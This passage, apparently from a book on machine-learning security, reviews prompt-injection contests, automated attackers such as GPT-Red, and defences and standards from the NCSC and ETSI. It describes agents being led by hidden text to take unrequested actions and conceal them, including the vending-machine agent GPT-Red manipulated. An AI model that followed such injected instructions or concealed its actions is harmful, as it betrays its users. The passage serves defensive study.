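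Each person attacked ten combinations of a system and a type of task. For every person assigned to a combination, OpenAI added \$30 to its bounty, which was shared by everyone who succeeded. Usually 17 people were assigned, making the bounty \$510. Anyone who succeeded alone took the whole bounty, so people had good reason to work on hard tasks and keep their methods to themselves.

The table also covers a version in which a second copy of the model checked whether each answer broke the rules. In the last column, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries is $1-(1-p)^{100}$, where $p$ is the success rate per try.

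| System | Average tries per task | Success per task | Success per try | Chance of a success in 100 independent tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% | 78% |
| After training | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% | 33% |
| After training, with a monitor | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% | 18% |

The training clearly helped, since people tried harder against the trained model and still succeeded on only a third as many tasks. But even at a success rate of 0.4% per try, someone who kept trying for an afternoon would have a reasonable chance of succeeding if the tries were independent.

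These tasks differ from the CV example because the attacker was the user, who wanted the model to break a rule set by someone with more authority. The results therefore provide little direct evidence about attacks hidden in documents. The trained model resisted every attack in one of OpenAI's internal tests of such injections, up from 44%, but that test used a fixed set of attacks. When Guo and colleagues trained a new attacking model against the finished system, its success rate started low and climbed throughout training, though the monitor slowed the climb considerably.

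### Why real tries are not independent

The figures for 100 tries assume that each try has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier tries. Attackers learn from their failures, so later tries are more likely to succeed. But some tasks may be nearly impossible for a given person, who would then do hardly better with 100 tries than with ten.

Suppose that in one case out of ten each try has a 4% chance, and in the other nine no try ever works. The average is still 0.4% per try. But the chance of a success within 100 tries is now

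$$0.1 \times (1 - 0.96^{100}) \approx 9.8\%,$$

instead of 33%. Something like this probably happened in OpenAI's test. At 0.4% per try, 52 independent tries would succeed about 19% of the time, and people succeeded on only 11.7% of tasks. (The rounding of 0.4% could move the 19% by about two points either way.) The successes were apparently bunched among some tasks and some people.

Tests of Claude Opus 4.6 show the same pattern more strongly. According to VentureBeat, the model's system card (the developer's report on its tests of a new model) gave results for an agent that operates a computer through its screen. Without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have passed 78.6% by the eighth. Attacks therefore succeeded almost at once in some scenarios and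 failed through all 200 attempts in others. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed.

The largest body of data on repeated attempts comes from a contest that the security firm Gray Swan ran with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, other companies, and the UK and US governments' AI testing bodies. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people attacked 13 models about 272,000 times and succeeded 8,648 times. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent carry out a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's reply to the user. For example, a user who asked for a summary of their email would get an ordinary summary and wouldn't learn that the agent had also marked an urgent message as read.

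Every model sometimes failed. The share of attacks that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants beat Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all of them. More capable models were not reliably safer, and a model's family mattered more to its safety than its capability did. These rates probably overstate the danger of a single attack in ordinary use, because contestants could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to cause.

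For each model, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, as it would if every attempt had the same chance. But a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. For several models the success rate rose after a few thousand attempts, perhaps because somebody had found an effective approach and reused it. One contestant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

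Attacks also carry over from one model to another, mostly from stronger models to weaker ones. Dziemian and colleagues collected 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where they succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who beats a strong model may therefore be able to beat many weaker ones with little extra effort.

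An attack that worked once didn't always work again on the same model, because language models choose their words partly at random. With the Claude and GPT models, at least half of the repeats succeeded, which is enough for an attacker who can send the same text several times.

### Automated attackers in 2026

In late 2025, people still did better than automated search. In July 2026, OpenAI announced an automated attacker that it said was much better than people. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, to write prompt injections. The training took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model.

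GPT-Red learned by self-play. In each round, it could change one item that another model would read, such as a search result or a file. It tested drafts on that model, saw how the model reacted and submitted a final version. GPT-Red earned a reward if the attack succeeded within the rules, and the defending model earned one if it resisted and also finished its user's task. Without the task requirement, a defender could have earned its reward by refusing to do anything.

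In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of attacks. Training against many different defenders produced more varied attacks. Tseng and colleagues had suggested a similar remedy for Go programs.

In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to generate attacks on a small open model, then trained the model on them. The attacker lacked such variety and concentrated on two templates. After the training, the success rate of one unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. *AutoPI* (2026) argues for the same reason that researchers should judge automated attackers partly by how many different kinds of attack they find.

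OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people on scenarios reused from the Gray Swan contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. According to the company's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of scenarios and people succeeded on 13%.

The gap is large, but it probably exaggerates the difference in skill. Wallace and colleagues describe their measure as an average success rate, so the 13% probably reflects how a typical contest attack did, whereas Nasr and colleagues counted a scenario as beaten if anybody managed it. Access to the target also mattered a lot. GPT-5.5, without the special training, did about as well as the people when it had to write a single attack blind, and much better once it could test its attacks on the target.

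GPT-Red also succeeded against a real AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, setting prices, ordering stock and talking to customers. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to \$0.50, order a new item worth over \$100 and offer it for \$0.50, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI reported the weaknesses and was testing new safeguards when it published the results.

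Automated attackers have therefore probably overtaken most people at writing text for a given place that causes a given action, which covers most of what the contests tested. Wallace and colleagues add that GPT-Red isn't universally better, because people may find scenarios or classes of attack that it never considered. The Marines who hid under a cardboard box did something like this. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red to itself, but GPT-5.5's results suggest that other developers, and eventually criminals, could achieve much of GPT-Red's ability with an ordinary model and a way to test attacks.

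### How the newest models fare

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In the contest scenarios, GPT-Red's average success rate per attempt against the new model was below 4%. The 84% figure is a share of scenarios, not attempts, so comparing the two doesn't show how much the defence improved. GPT-5.6 also resisted every human attack saved from the contest except one, which the researchers judged had been wrongly marked as a success. The main version, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections.

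GPT-5.6 did worse in tests using attacks and tasks that the researchers had held back. These included some of the strongest attacks and whole categories of task, such as agentic coding, and the model resisted between just over half and 89% of attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) also reports that attacks succeeded more often when they arrived through tools and outside content, as the hidden text in the CV does, than through the chat.

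GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5. The test against GPT-5.6 was adaptive, because GPT-Red could query the model and adjust its attacks. But OpenAI's figures don't measure what an attacker could do after further training against GPT-5.6 itself. In Go, repaired programs stopped the old attackers and then lost to retrained ones.

Anthropic has reported similar progress. According to The Decoder, the system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that no attacks succeeded across 129 scenarios for browser agents. In Gray Swan's test, attackers succeeded against the model 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. For the later GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says only that it is "significantly more robust to prompt injections than GPT-5.6 Sol".

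Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a very good result, though it is consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3%. Even a much lower rate could matter, because an attacker can send the same text to many people. A message that hijacks one assistant in 10,000 would hijack a thousand if it reached ten million.

He and colleagues had some success with much smaller models. They trained two open models to check, before each action, whether it followed from the user's request, which the attacker can't alter. Six automated adaptive attacks each succeeded less than 10% of the time, averaging 2.92% against one model and 3.75% against the other. These averages match seven and nine successes in 240 trials, which is a small sample. Because the attacks were automated, it is hard to tell how the method would do against a crowd of human contestants.

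More public contests will follow. *Beam Model Technical Report (2026)*, from the developer Reflection, lists six rounds of the Gray Swan contest up to August 2026. It also describes a new three-week bounty, with large prizes, for attacks on agents set up the way companies deploy them.

### Limiting what a deceived model can do

David C advises designers to assume that some prompt injection attacks will succeed, while reducing the chance of an attack and the harm it can do. He compares the model to a "confused deputy", a security term for a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because nobody can remove the confusion completely.

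Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that many weaknesses in AI systems have no known fix, but that engineers can build a secure system from insecure components if they put proper controls around them.

The controls have to work without relying on the model's judgement. If an agent may send email only to addresses in the company's directory, ordinary code can check each address before the message goes out. Injected text can't persuade the code to skip the check, because the code never reads that text. David C also recommends a rule from an online discussion, that a model handling somebody's text should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, an assistant that reads email from strangers couldn't use any tools that strangers shouldn't use.

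He also recommends keeping logs, because attackers usually need to refine an attack and their failed attempts leave traces. At a success rate of 0.4% per try, an attacker would need about 250 tries on average. Logging helps less if the attacker can practise on another copy of the same model, as Ashkenazy and Zini did with Cylance's antivirus product.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) describes six ways to build agents that resist prompt injection. All six follow the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with serious consequences. In one pattern, the model only chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees what they return. In another, it commits to a plan before it reads anything from outside. A third gives each document to a separate model that can return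 only a narrow kind of answer.

The recruiting assistant could use the separate models. Each would read one CV and return a score from 1 to 10, and ordinary code would sort the scores. Hidden text could still raise its own candidate's score, so a person should read the top CVs. But the text couldn't lower a rival's score or email anyone the list of applicants. The firm would lose some useful features. For example, the assistant couldn't compare two candidates' experience directly, because no model would see both CVs.

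*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a more ambitious system called CaMeL. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the meeting time in Priya's latest email and add it to the calendar. One model receives only this request and writes a short program to fetch the email, extract the time and create the calendar entry. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and extracts the time. An injection in the email might produce the wrong time, but it can't add a step to the program.

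The software that runs the program also records where each piece of data came from and who may see it. Before every action, it checks these records against prewritten rules. One rule might forbid sending a private file to an address that appeared in an incoming email. This design is closer to the parameterised query, because the command exists before the untrusted text arrives.

Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar systems out of their test because the attacks were guaranteed to fail in most of the test's scenarios. They said these systems are not a complete solution, because they suit a limited set of tasks and make agents noticeably less useful. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The stricter filters caused larger losses, though the tests used different set-ups. Somebody also has to write the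 rules, and rules that are too strict will block legitimate work or make the system keep asking the user for permission.

The loss is much larger when the next step depends on the content of untrusted text. A user may ask an agent to do whatever a customer asks for in an email, or to follow the installation instructions on a web page. A program written beforehand can't include steps that nobody knows yet, and an agent that works them out from the untrusted text is open to injection again. The designer can limit such an agent to actions that are easy to undo, or have a person approve each important action. David C adds that a language model may not be a good choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

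## The published principles for securing machine learning

David C's advice to expect some successful attacks, and to limit the harm they can do, concerns language models. His agency, the NCSC, had published broader guidance years earlier in *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022), three months before ChatGPT's release. The agency revised it in May 2024 as *Machine learning principles*. Both versions are for anyone who builds, deploys or runs a system with an ML component, whatever kind of data or model it uses. ETSI, a European standards body, has since turned related advice into a formal standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

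The NCSC developed its first version by red teaming a generic ML workflow, which means playing the attacker to find weaknesses. That version had 16 principles. The revised one has 15, in five parts:

| Stage | Principles |
|---|---|
| Design | Raise awareness of threats; model the threats to the system; minimise an adversary's knowledge; analyse weaknesses specific to ML |
| Development | Secure the supply chain; secure the development infrastructure; manage models and datasets throughout their life; choose a model for security as well as performance |
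| Deployment | Protect information that could help an attacker; monitor and log what users do |
| Operation | Control the risks of continual learning; clean up inputs; prepare for incidents and reports of vulnerabilities |
| End of life | Dispose of models and data properly; share the lessons |

Much of the published advice is ordinary computer security, such as keeping software up to date and controlling who can access it. The rest deals with weaknesses specific to ML. The attacks on Cylance, Proofpoint and other systems give a rough idea of how much the advice would have helped.

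### Planning for the model to fail

NCSC tells designers to treat the model as one component of a larger system, and to work out what would happen if its error rate suddenly rose. They can then add checks outside the model, such as fixed rules. If the model misses a share $m$ of attacks, a separate check misses a share $r$, and the two fail independently, the share that gets past both is

$$m \times r .$$

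Skylight got 88.54% of malicious files past Cylance's model by adding strings to them. A second check that ignored strings and caught 60% of malware would have cut that to about 35%. The benefit would shrink over time, because an attacker with a copy of the product could test files against both checks. Extra components can also help attackers. Cylance's product already had a second mechanism, a list of exceptions, and the researchers learned from it which game's strings to add.

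If the makers of the Marines' detector had asked how an intruder might avoid looking like a person, they would probably have thought of a disguise, and they could have tested a cardboard box in an afternoon. They would then have known about the weakness, though not how to remove it. Threat modelling also depends on the planners' imagination. Microsoft had prepared Tay for many kinds of abuse but overlooked the kind that succeeded.

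The agency also wants developers to red team their own systems for weaknesses specific to ML. For firms that can't afford a dedicated team, it recommends a "red teaming mindset" and automated tools that run known attacks. Cylance would have benefited from this. Two outsiders found the bypass in about a week, and the company's own staff, who knew about the exceptions and the training data, would probably have been quicker. They could have removed the worst features before anybody published the bypass, although CERT/CC thought attackers still had enough room to evade the repaired product.

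Automated tools are a poor substitute. Two of the prompt injection defences stopped the standard attack every time but failed against most adaptive attacks, so a firm that tested only the standard attack would have approved both.

### Where the data and the model come from

Whoever creates or labels the training data influences how the model behaves. The NCSC therefore advises developers to vet suppliers and labellers, or to split up a dataset so that no single labeller sees all of it. It recommends using untrusted data only as a last resort. The same care applies to ready-made models. The agency cites researchers who altered a language model to give false answers, then uploaded it to a public site disguised as a clean copy of a popular model.

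The NCSC's example of poisoning is Tay, an odd choice for this principle because the abuse came from users after release, and checking suppliers would have done little to prevent it. The principle would have helped more with the image collections that anyone could poison by buying expired domains, because a published hash for each picture lets users detect whether it has been replaced.

Developers of large language models can hardly follow the advice about last resorts, because most of their text comes from the public web. The NCSC concedes that methods for finding poisoned data have been tested mainly in academia. Lancaster University's *Lancaster researchers identify 'blind spots' in AI security research*, which describes a review of more than 9,100 sources, also lists ways to verify the integrity of training data among the methods researchers still need to develop.

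ETSI more modestly requires developers who use public data to document where they got it. They should record at least the source and the time of collection, because they will probably discover any poisoning only after training, if at all. These records make it easier to clean up after an attack but don't prevent it. ETSI also requires developers to rerun evaluations on any released model they intend to use. That would catch a model that somebody had made worse in general, but not a well-made backdoor, which need not affect ordinary test scores.

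Poisoning is hard to detect, which is a reason to doubt some figures on how common it is. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) cites research finding that about a quarter of organisations had suffered it, but most victims of a competent attack wouldn't know.

### The simplest adequate model

NCSC advises data scientists to start with classical techniques that people can interpret, and to choose a neural network only when the task needs one. Among its reasons is that a model with more capacity than its data can pin down behaves unreliably over more of the possible inputs. A small example shows why. Suppose the training data contain two points, at $x=0$ and $x=1$, and both of these functions fit them perfectly:

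$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = x + 2x(x-1).$$

At $x=3$, $f$ gives 3 and $g$ gives 15. If the developer allows only straight lines, only one fits the two points. If the developer also allows curves, $f$ and $g$ fit the data equally well, and an attacker can look for inputs where the fitted curve is badly wrong.

Simple models don't always make an attacker's job harder, though. Linear models are the easiest to copy, and spammers first used good word attacks on filters that add up weights. Simplicity mainly helps the maker, who can read the model. Cylance's staff had no list of weights to read, but anyone who printed out the weights of Lowd and Meek's maximum entropy filter could have spotted the single feature it weighted too heavily and limited that feature's influence, without staging an attack.

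The choice of features may matter more than the choice of model. In the tests of Windows malware detectors, whether a detector withstood the attacks depended largely on which features it used.

The principle of keeping models simple is most useful for narrow jobs such as sorting mail, because no simple model plays Go well or holds a conversation. Developers of bigger systems can still remove functions they don't need. ETSI requires developers to manage the risk from such functions, and gives the example of a model that handles several kinds of input in a system that uses only one. A CV screener that reads only text doesn't need to accept images, which could contain instructions to the model.

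### Outputs and queries

The NCSC's advice to give users no more detail than they need closely fits Proofpoint's leak. In the experiments on copying linear models, hiding the scores raised the number of queries needed about fiftyfold. The agency suggests different levels of detail for ordinary users, engineers and administrators, and wants default settings to be secure. Proofpoint's product had a setting that would have stopped the bounce messages, but customers had to choose it.

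This advice helps less when the software runs on the attacker's machine. Ashkenazy and Zini called Cylance's scoring component directly, and anyone can download KataGo's network. The agency also admits that some attacks need only the model's final answer.

Monitoring has the same limitation, since a firm can watch only the queries that reach it. Its benefit depends on how soon the firm steps in. If each try succeeds 0.4% of the time, the rate for GPT-5 Mini after its special training, blocking an account after 20 failures leaves the attacker about an 8% chance of success, compared with 33% for 100 tries. But somebody with 50 accounts gets 1,000 tries, and the chance rises to 98%. These figures are only a guide, because real tries aren't independent. They also assume that the service can recognise a failed attack, which is easier when the model refuses a request than when it quietly ignores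 a hidden instruction.

ETSI requires developers who offer outside customers an interface to a model to protect it against attacks through that interface, and gives rate limits as an example. The campaigns to distil Claude showed that limits on each account aren't enough.

### Learning after release

The NCSC defines continual learning broadly, as any case in which data collected during operation affect the model's behaviour. That would cover Tay even if it only stored users' phrases and never changed its weights. The agency advises developers to treat each retrained model as a new one and test it before release. They can also run it beside the old one, try it on a small group of users first, and have a person review it whenever its measurements drift too far.

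If Tay did learn abuse from its users, testing each update before release would probably have caught the worst of it, though the chatbot would have learned a day late. Testing would not have stopped the posts that users dictated with "repeat after me." Nobody outside Microsoft knows what share of the abuse came from those posts, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

Testing updates works better against general damage than against a backdoor, because ordinary test data won't contain the attacker's trigger. Local learning, in which each user's copy learns only from that user's data, helps with both because a poisoner can corrupt only their own copy.

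Long delays in updating a model are also risky, as the agency recognises when it says that continual learning creates a "moving target" for attackers. Monthly retraining greatly reduced evasion of one Android malware detector, and a firm that took six months to approve each update would lose much of that benefit.

### The gap where the Go programs are

Both versions of the NCSC's guidance exclude reinforcement learning, which is how KataGo learns. The NCSC explains that developers build reinforcement learning systems in a fundamentally different way, and says only that the principles may provide a foundation for securing them.

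Several of the principles would not have applied to KataGo. It makes its own training data, so there is no supplier to vet, and its network is public, so there are no queries to monitor. Red teaming does apply. David Wu knew from his own tests that programs misjudged rings, but he began to repair KataGo only a year or more later, after seeing someone steer it into such a position and win. The repair only partly worked, because an attacker that trained against the repaired program still won many games.

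In 2022 the exclusion affected mostly games and robots. Developers now regularly use reinforcement learning to train language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 series, so the exclusion applies to part of the training of the systems that firms most want to secure. ETSI does not exclude reinforcement learning, but has no provisions specific to it either. One useful addition would be to ask which situations never arise in training, since the ring attack came from such a situation.

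### Secrecy and Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in *La cryptographie militaire* that a military cipher must not need to be kept secret, and that its capture by the enemy should cause no trouble. Modern cryptography follows this rule. Anybody can read how a standard cipher works, and the only secret is a key, which its owner can quickly replace.

The NCSC's advice to minimise an adversary's knowledge seems to conflict with Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should be just as safe after its design leaks. The agency warns that publishing too much about a model's performance, design or training data can help an attacker. It also suggests that a web-hosted system with public source code may need more defences than a closed one behind a controlled interface.

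The argument for secrecy is that ML models have no equivalent of a strong cipher. If anyone who knows a model well can break it, hiding the design is one of the few ways to make attacks harder. The tests on commercial cars support this, since most of the patterns that researchers designed using public detectors failed on the cars. Gmail shows the risk of openness, because Google had published its file-type model and anybody could compute an attack on it.

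The argument against secrecy is that attackers usually find out what they need. Skylight bought Cylance's product, Pearce and Landers read the bounce messages, and anyone who wants to study a particular car can rent one. Secrecy also keeps out people who would report a weakness. Outside researchers found KataGo's blind spot because its network was public, and its developer could then train the network against that weakness. A secret may also give its owner false confidence. Cylance stored only hashes of the strings its model trusted, but Skylight's researchers guessed the right strings from the name of a game.

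Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, argue that a secret is worth relying on only if its owner can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. A cipher's key meets both conditions, but a model's weights mostly don't, because replacing them means retraining and every answer reveals a little about them. If a linear model returns exact scores, an attacker can soon recover all of its weights.

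Even a secret that passes may not protect much. Data Sentinel, the prompt injection defence that relies on a hidden word, can use a new word every time. But the attacker doesn't need to learn the word, only to write text that leaves the model able to repeat it. The automated attack on this defence succeeded every time.

In practice, the two views conflict less than they seem to. A firm can test its system as if the attacker knows everything about it, and still publish no more than it has to. The mistake is to rely on secrecy to keep the system safe. Google's repair of the Gmail model is a better example to follow, because it made the model itself harder to fool.

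### Least privilege and fail-safe defaults

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder faced a similar problem with the shared computers of the 1970s, whose operating systems nobody could prove free of flaws. Their paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) sets out eight design principles. One of them, open design, applies Kerckhoffs's rule to computers. Two others, least privilege and fail-safe defaults, are at least as useful for ML.

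Under least privilege, every program and user has only the access needed for the job. Suppose that 1,000 CVs contain hidden instructions and a screening assistant follows 1% of them. If it can send email outside the firm, it may leak applicants' details ten times. Without that permission, it can't leak them by email even if it follows the instructions in all 1,000. Training the model to resist such instructions lowers the 1%, while removing the permission limits the harm from attacks that still succeed. David C's argument that a language model is a confusable deputy leads to the same advice.

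In its principles, the NCSC applies least privilege mainly to staff who use the training environment, though it also suggests limiting a chatbot's access to private data. ETSI goes further and requires developers and operators to give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and to assess the risks of those permissions.

Least privilege would have done little to protect Cylance, Proofpoint or the phishing detector, because those models have no tools to misuse and the attacker's goal is to get a wrong verdict.

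Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless a rule permits it, so a mistake leads to a refusal. Most antivirus products do the opposite and let a program run unless something marks it as malicious. A firm that allowed only approved programs would block the password-stealing tool Mimikatz whatever strings it contained, because nobody had approved it. Staff would have to wait for approval whenever they needed new software, which an office may accept but a home user won't. Password managers apply the same idea to phishing. They offer a saved password only at the web address where the user saved it, so they don't offer it on a fake site, even one with a perfect copy of the bank's logo.

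Refusing by default is better at keeping people safe than at keeping a service running. For example, a driverless taxi that stops when its software is uncertain is following a fail-safe rule, and protesters in San Francisco disabled taxis by deliberately triggering that rule.

### Testing by people who know the defence

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues also give the rule that has best survived the later evidence, which is that the people who test a defence should know how it works and design their attacks to beat it. To see why, let $s(a,d)$ be the success rate of attack $a$ against defence $d$. The defence's robustness is

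$$r(d) = 1 - \max_a s(a,d) .$$

Running a single attack $a_0$ shows only that $r(d)$ is at most $1 - s(a_0,d)$. For PIGuard, the standard attack gave an upper bound of 100%, and the adaptive search lowered it to 29%. A failed attack never proves that the defence is strong, because a better attack may exist.

One published check for faulty tests of a defence is to let the attack change the input without limit. The attack should then always succeed. If it doesn't, the attack is faulty, and the defence's score is meaningless.

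The NCSC's advice on cleaning up inputs says that compressing an image as a JPEG could in some cases stop attacks that rely on tiny changes. Compression also obstructs an attacker who uses gradients, because it rounds numbers and rounding has no useful gradient. But *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes an easy way round such steps. The attacker compresses the image as usual, then computes the gradient as if compression had left the image unchanged. Compression changes the image so little that this gradient is accurate enough for the attack to work. The method reduced the accuracy of a defence built from such transformations to zero. A tester who ran only an ordinary gradient attack would have thought the defence strong.

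Neither the NCSC nor ETSI asks for tests by people who know the defence and have time to adapt to it. ETSI requires developers to test every released system as part of a security assessment, and recommends independent testers with relevant skills. A firm could meet both provisions by running a list of old attacks. Requiring testers to know the defence and have time to adapt would probably do more for security than several of the existing provisions.

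Adaptive testing also has drawbacks. It needs skilled people, and its results go out of date as attackers improve. A firm must also show its design to outsiders, which conflicts with the advice on secrecy, though a confidentiality agreement can deal with that. Nobody can test a system against everything AI-driven attackers might do, according to Powell's *Securing the age of AI*, which reports an interview with the NCSC's technical director for the security of AI research. This is a good reason to limit a model's privileges as well as test it.

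### How definite the guidance is

When the first version came out, Nigel Cannings, founder of the compliance software company Intelligent Voice, told Tech Monitor that the principles were "vague" and borrowed much from conventional software security. He thought more detail would have conveyed the risks better, though he didn't think the principles were wrong. Todd Weiss, an analyst at Futurum Research, praised the principles for encouraging firms to think about the problem.

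The revision is somewhat more specific, naming tools and giving rules of thumb such as 1,000 images for each class in computer vision. It still leaves out the numbers developers would most want, such as how many queries should raise suspicion. This is reasonable, because the right number for a spam filter would be wrong for a bank, and the NCSC says plainly that it isn't offering a checklist or a way to grade systems. The disadvantage is that no firm can be shown to have fallen short of the principles. Cylance could have said in 2019 that it had weighed security against accuracy, and nobody could have disproved it.

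The agency writes, "It will never be possible to guarantee complete security against attackers," and adds that existing defences have significant limitations.

ETSI's 13 principles are more definite because they contain numbered provisions, each addressed to developers, operators or the people who control the data. "Shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Some provisions are easy to check, such as the one on publishing a policy for people who want to report a vulnerability. Such a policy might have eased the dispute between Skylight and Cylance, although Skylight didn't regard its bypass as a vulnerability. Another provision requires developers to tell operators about threats they can't resolve, and operators to tell users, so a firm that sells an assistant open to prompt injection would have to disclose that.

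One of the central provisions is much harder to check. ETSI requires developers and operators to ensure that their systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks". Hardly any system described in the research would meet a literal reading of this requirement, and ETSI itself says that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems whatever controls people apply. An assessor will have to decide what withstanding an attack means, and the answer will depend largely on which attacks are used in the test.

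### What is compulsory by late 2026

Official advice on securing AI became a European standard in about two years. In November 2023 the NCSC, its US counterpart CISA and agencies in other countries, including the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023), issued guidelines for developing AI systems securely. The NCSC says its principles help underpin these guidelines. In January 2025 the UK government published a voluntary code of practice. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the European standard is based on both the guidelines and the code. ETSI first published it as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025, and adopted it as a full European standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December that year.

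National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the ETSI standard and to withdraw any that conflicted with it. Estonia's edition took effect on 31 December 2025, Slovenia published the standard a week later, and Serbia's edition followed in March. National adoption makes the standard official but does not make it law. Estonia's catalogue lists no directive or regulation behind it, so a firm has to comply only if a customer, a contract or some other rule requires it. ETSI has also prepared a companion specification that buyers could use to assess compliance.

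The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires makers of high-risk systems to take measures, where appropriate, against poisoned data and inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes. It leaves the details to standards.

Britain has no equivalent. In its *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, the NCSC says it is neither a policy department nor a regulator, so it can't enforce its own principles. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was before the House of Lords, and that the government was considering how to identify and report serious AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that the plans included "no obligation on AI developers". She said even incident reporting might apply only to operators of essential services that suffer an attack, not to AI companies.

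In 2026 the NCSC published a paper that sorts attacks on ML into seven classes. According to Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems*, it links them to eight goals an attacker might have. Most of the attacks on Cylance, the phishing detector and the person detector would fall under its class for manipulating a model's input, and the copying of Proofpoint's filter would fall under model characterisation. Other classes cover attacks on hardware and the malicious training of models, and the agency wants more research on both. It says that defences specific to ML are often not yet mature or widely deployed. In the US, Vassilev and colleagues released a new draft of NIST's taxonomy on 9 November 2026, with comments due by 18 December. The draft is meant to inform later standards and imposes no requirements itself.

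### Evidence that anyone follows the advice

Adoption by a standards body shows only that a text is available. There is much less evidence about what firms do. The UK government's *Research on the cyber security of AI*, a collection of surveys and reviews, dates from the government that left office in 2024. It predates the code of practice, so it can't show the code's effect, but it could serve as a baseline for measuring it.

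Public bodies may provide better evidence, because they can be required to keep records. NCSC Ireland's *Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector* turns national guidance into controls for individual projects and ties them to the security framework that public bodies are already assessed against. If the assessors publish their findings, readers could see which controls public bodies apply and which they skip.

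There appears to be no published comparison of attacks on firms that follow the principles and firms that don't. Such a study would be hard to do because firms that adopt guidance early are probably more careful in other ways, and victims often don't know that an attack has succeeded or prefer not to say. A fairer experiment would give adaptive testers the same budget to attack a product before and after its makers applied the standard, much as OpenAI paid people to attack one model before and after training.
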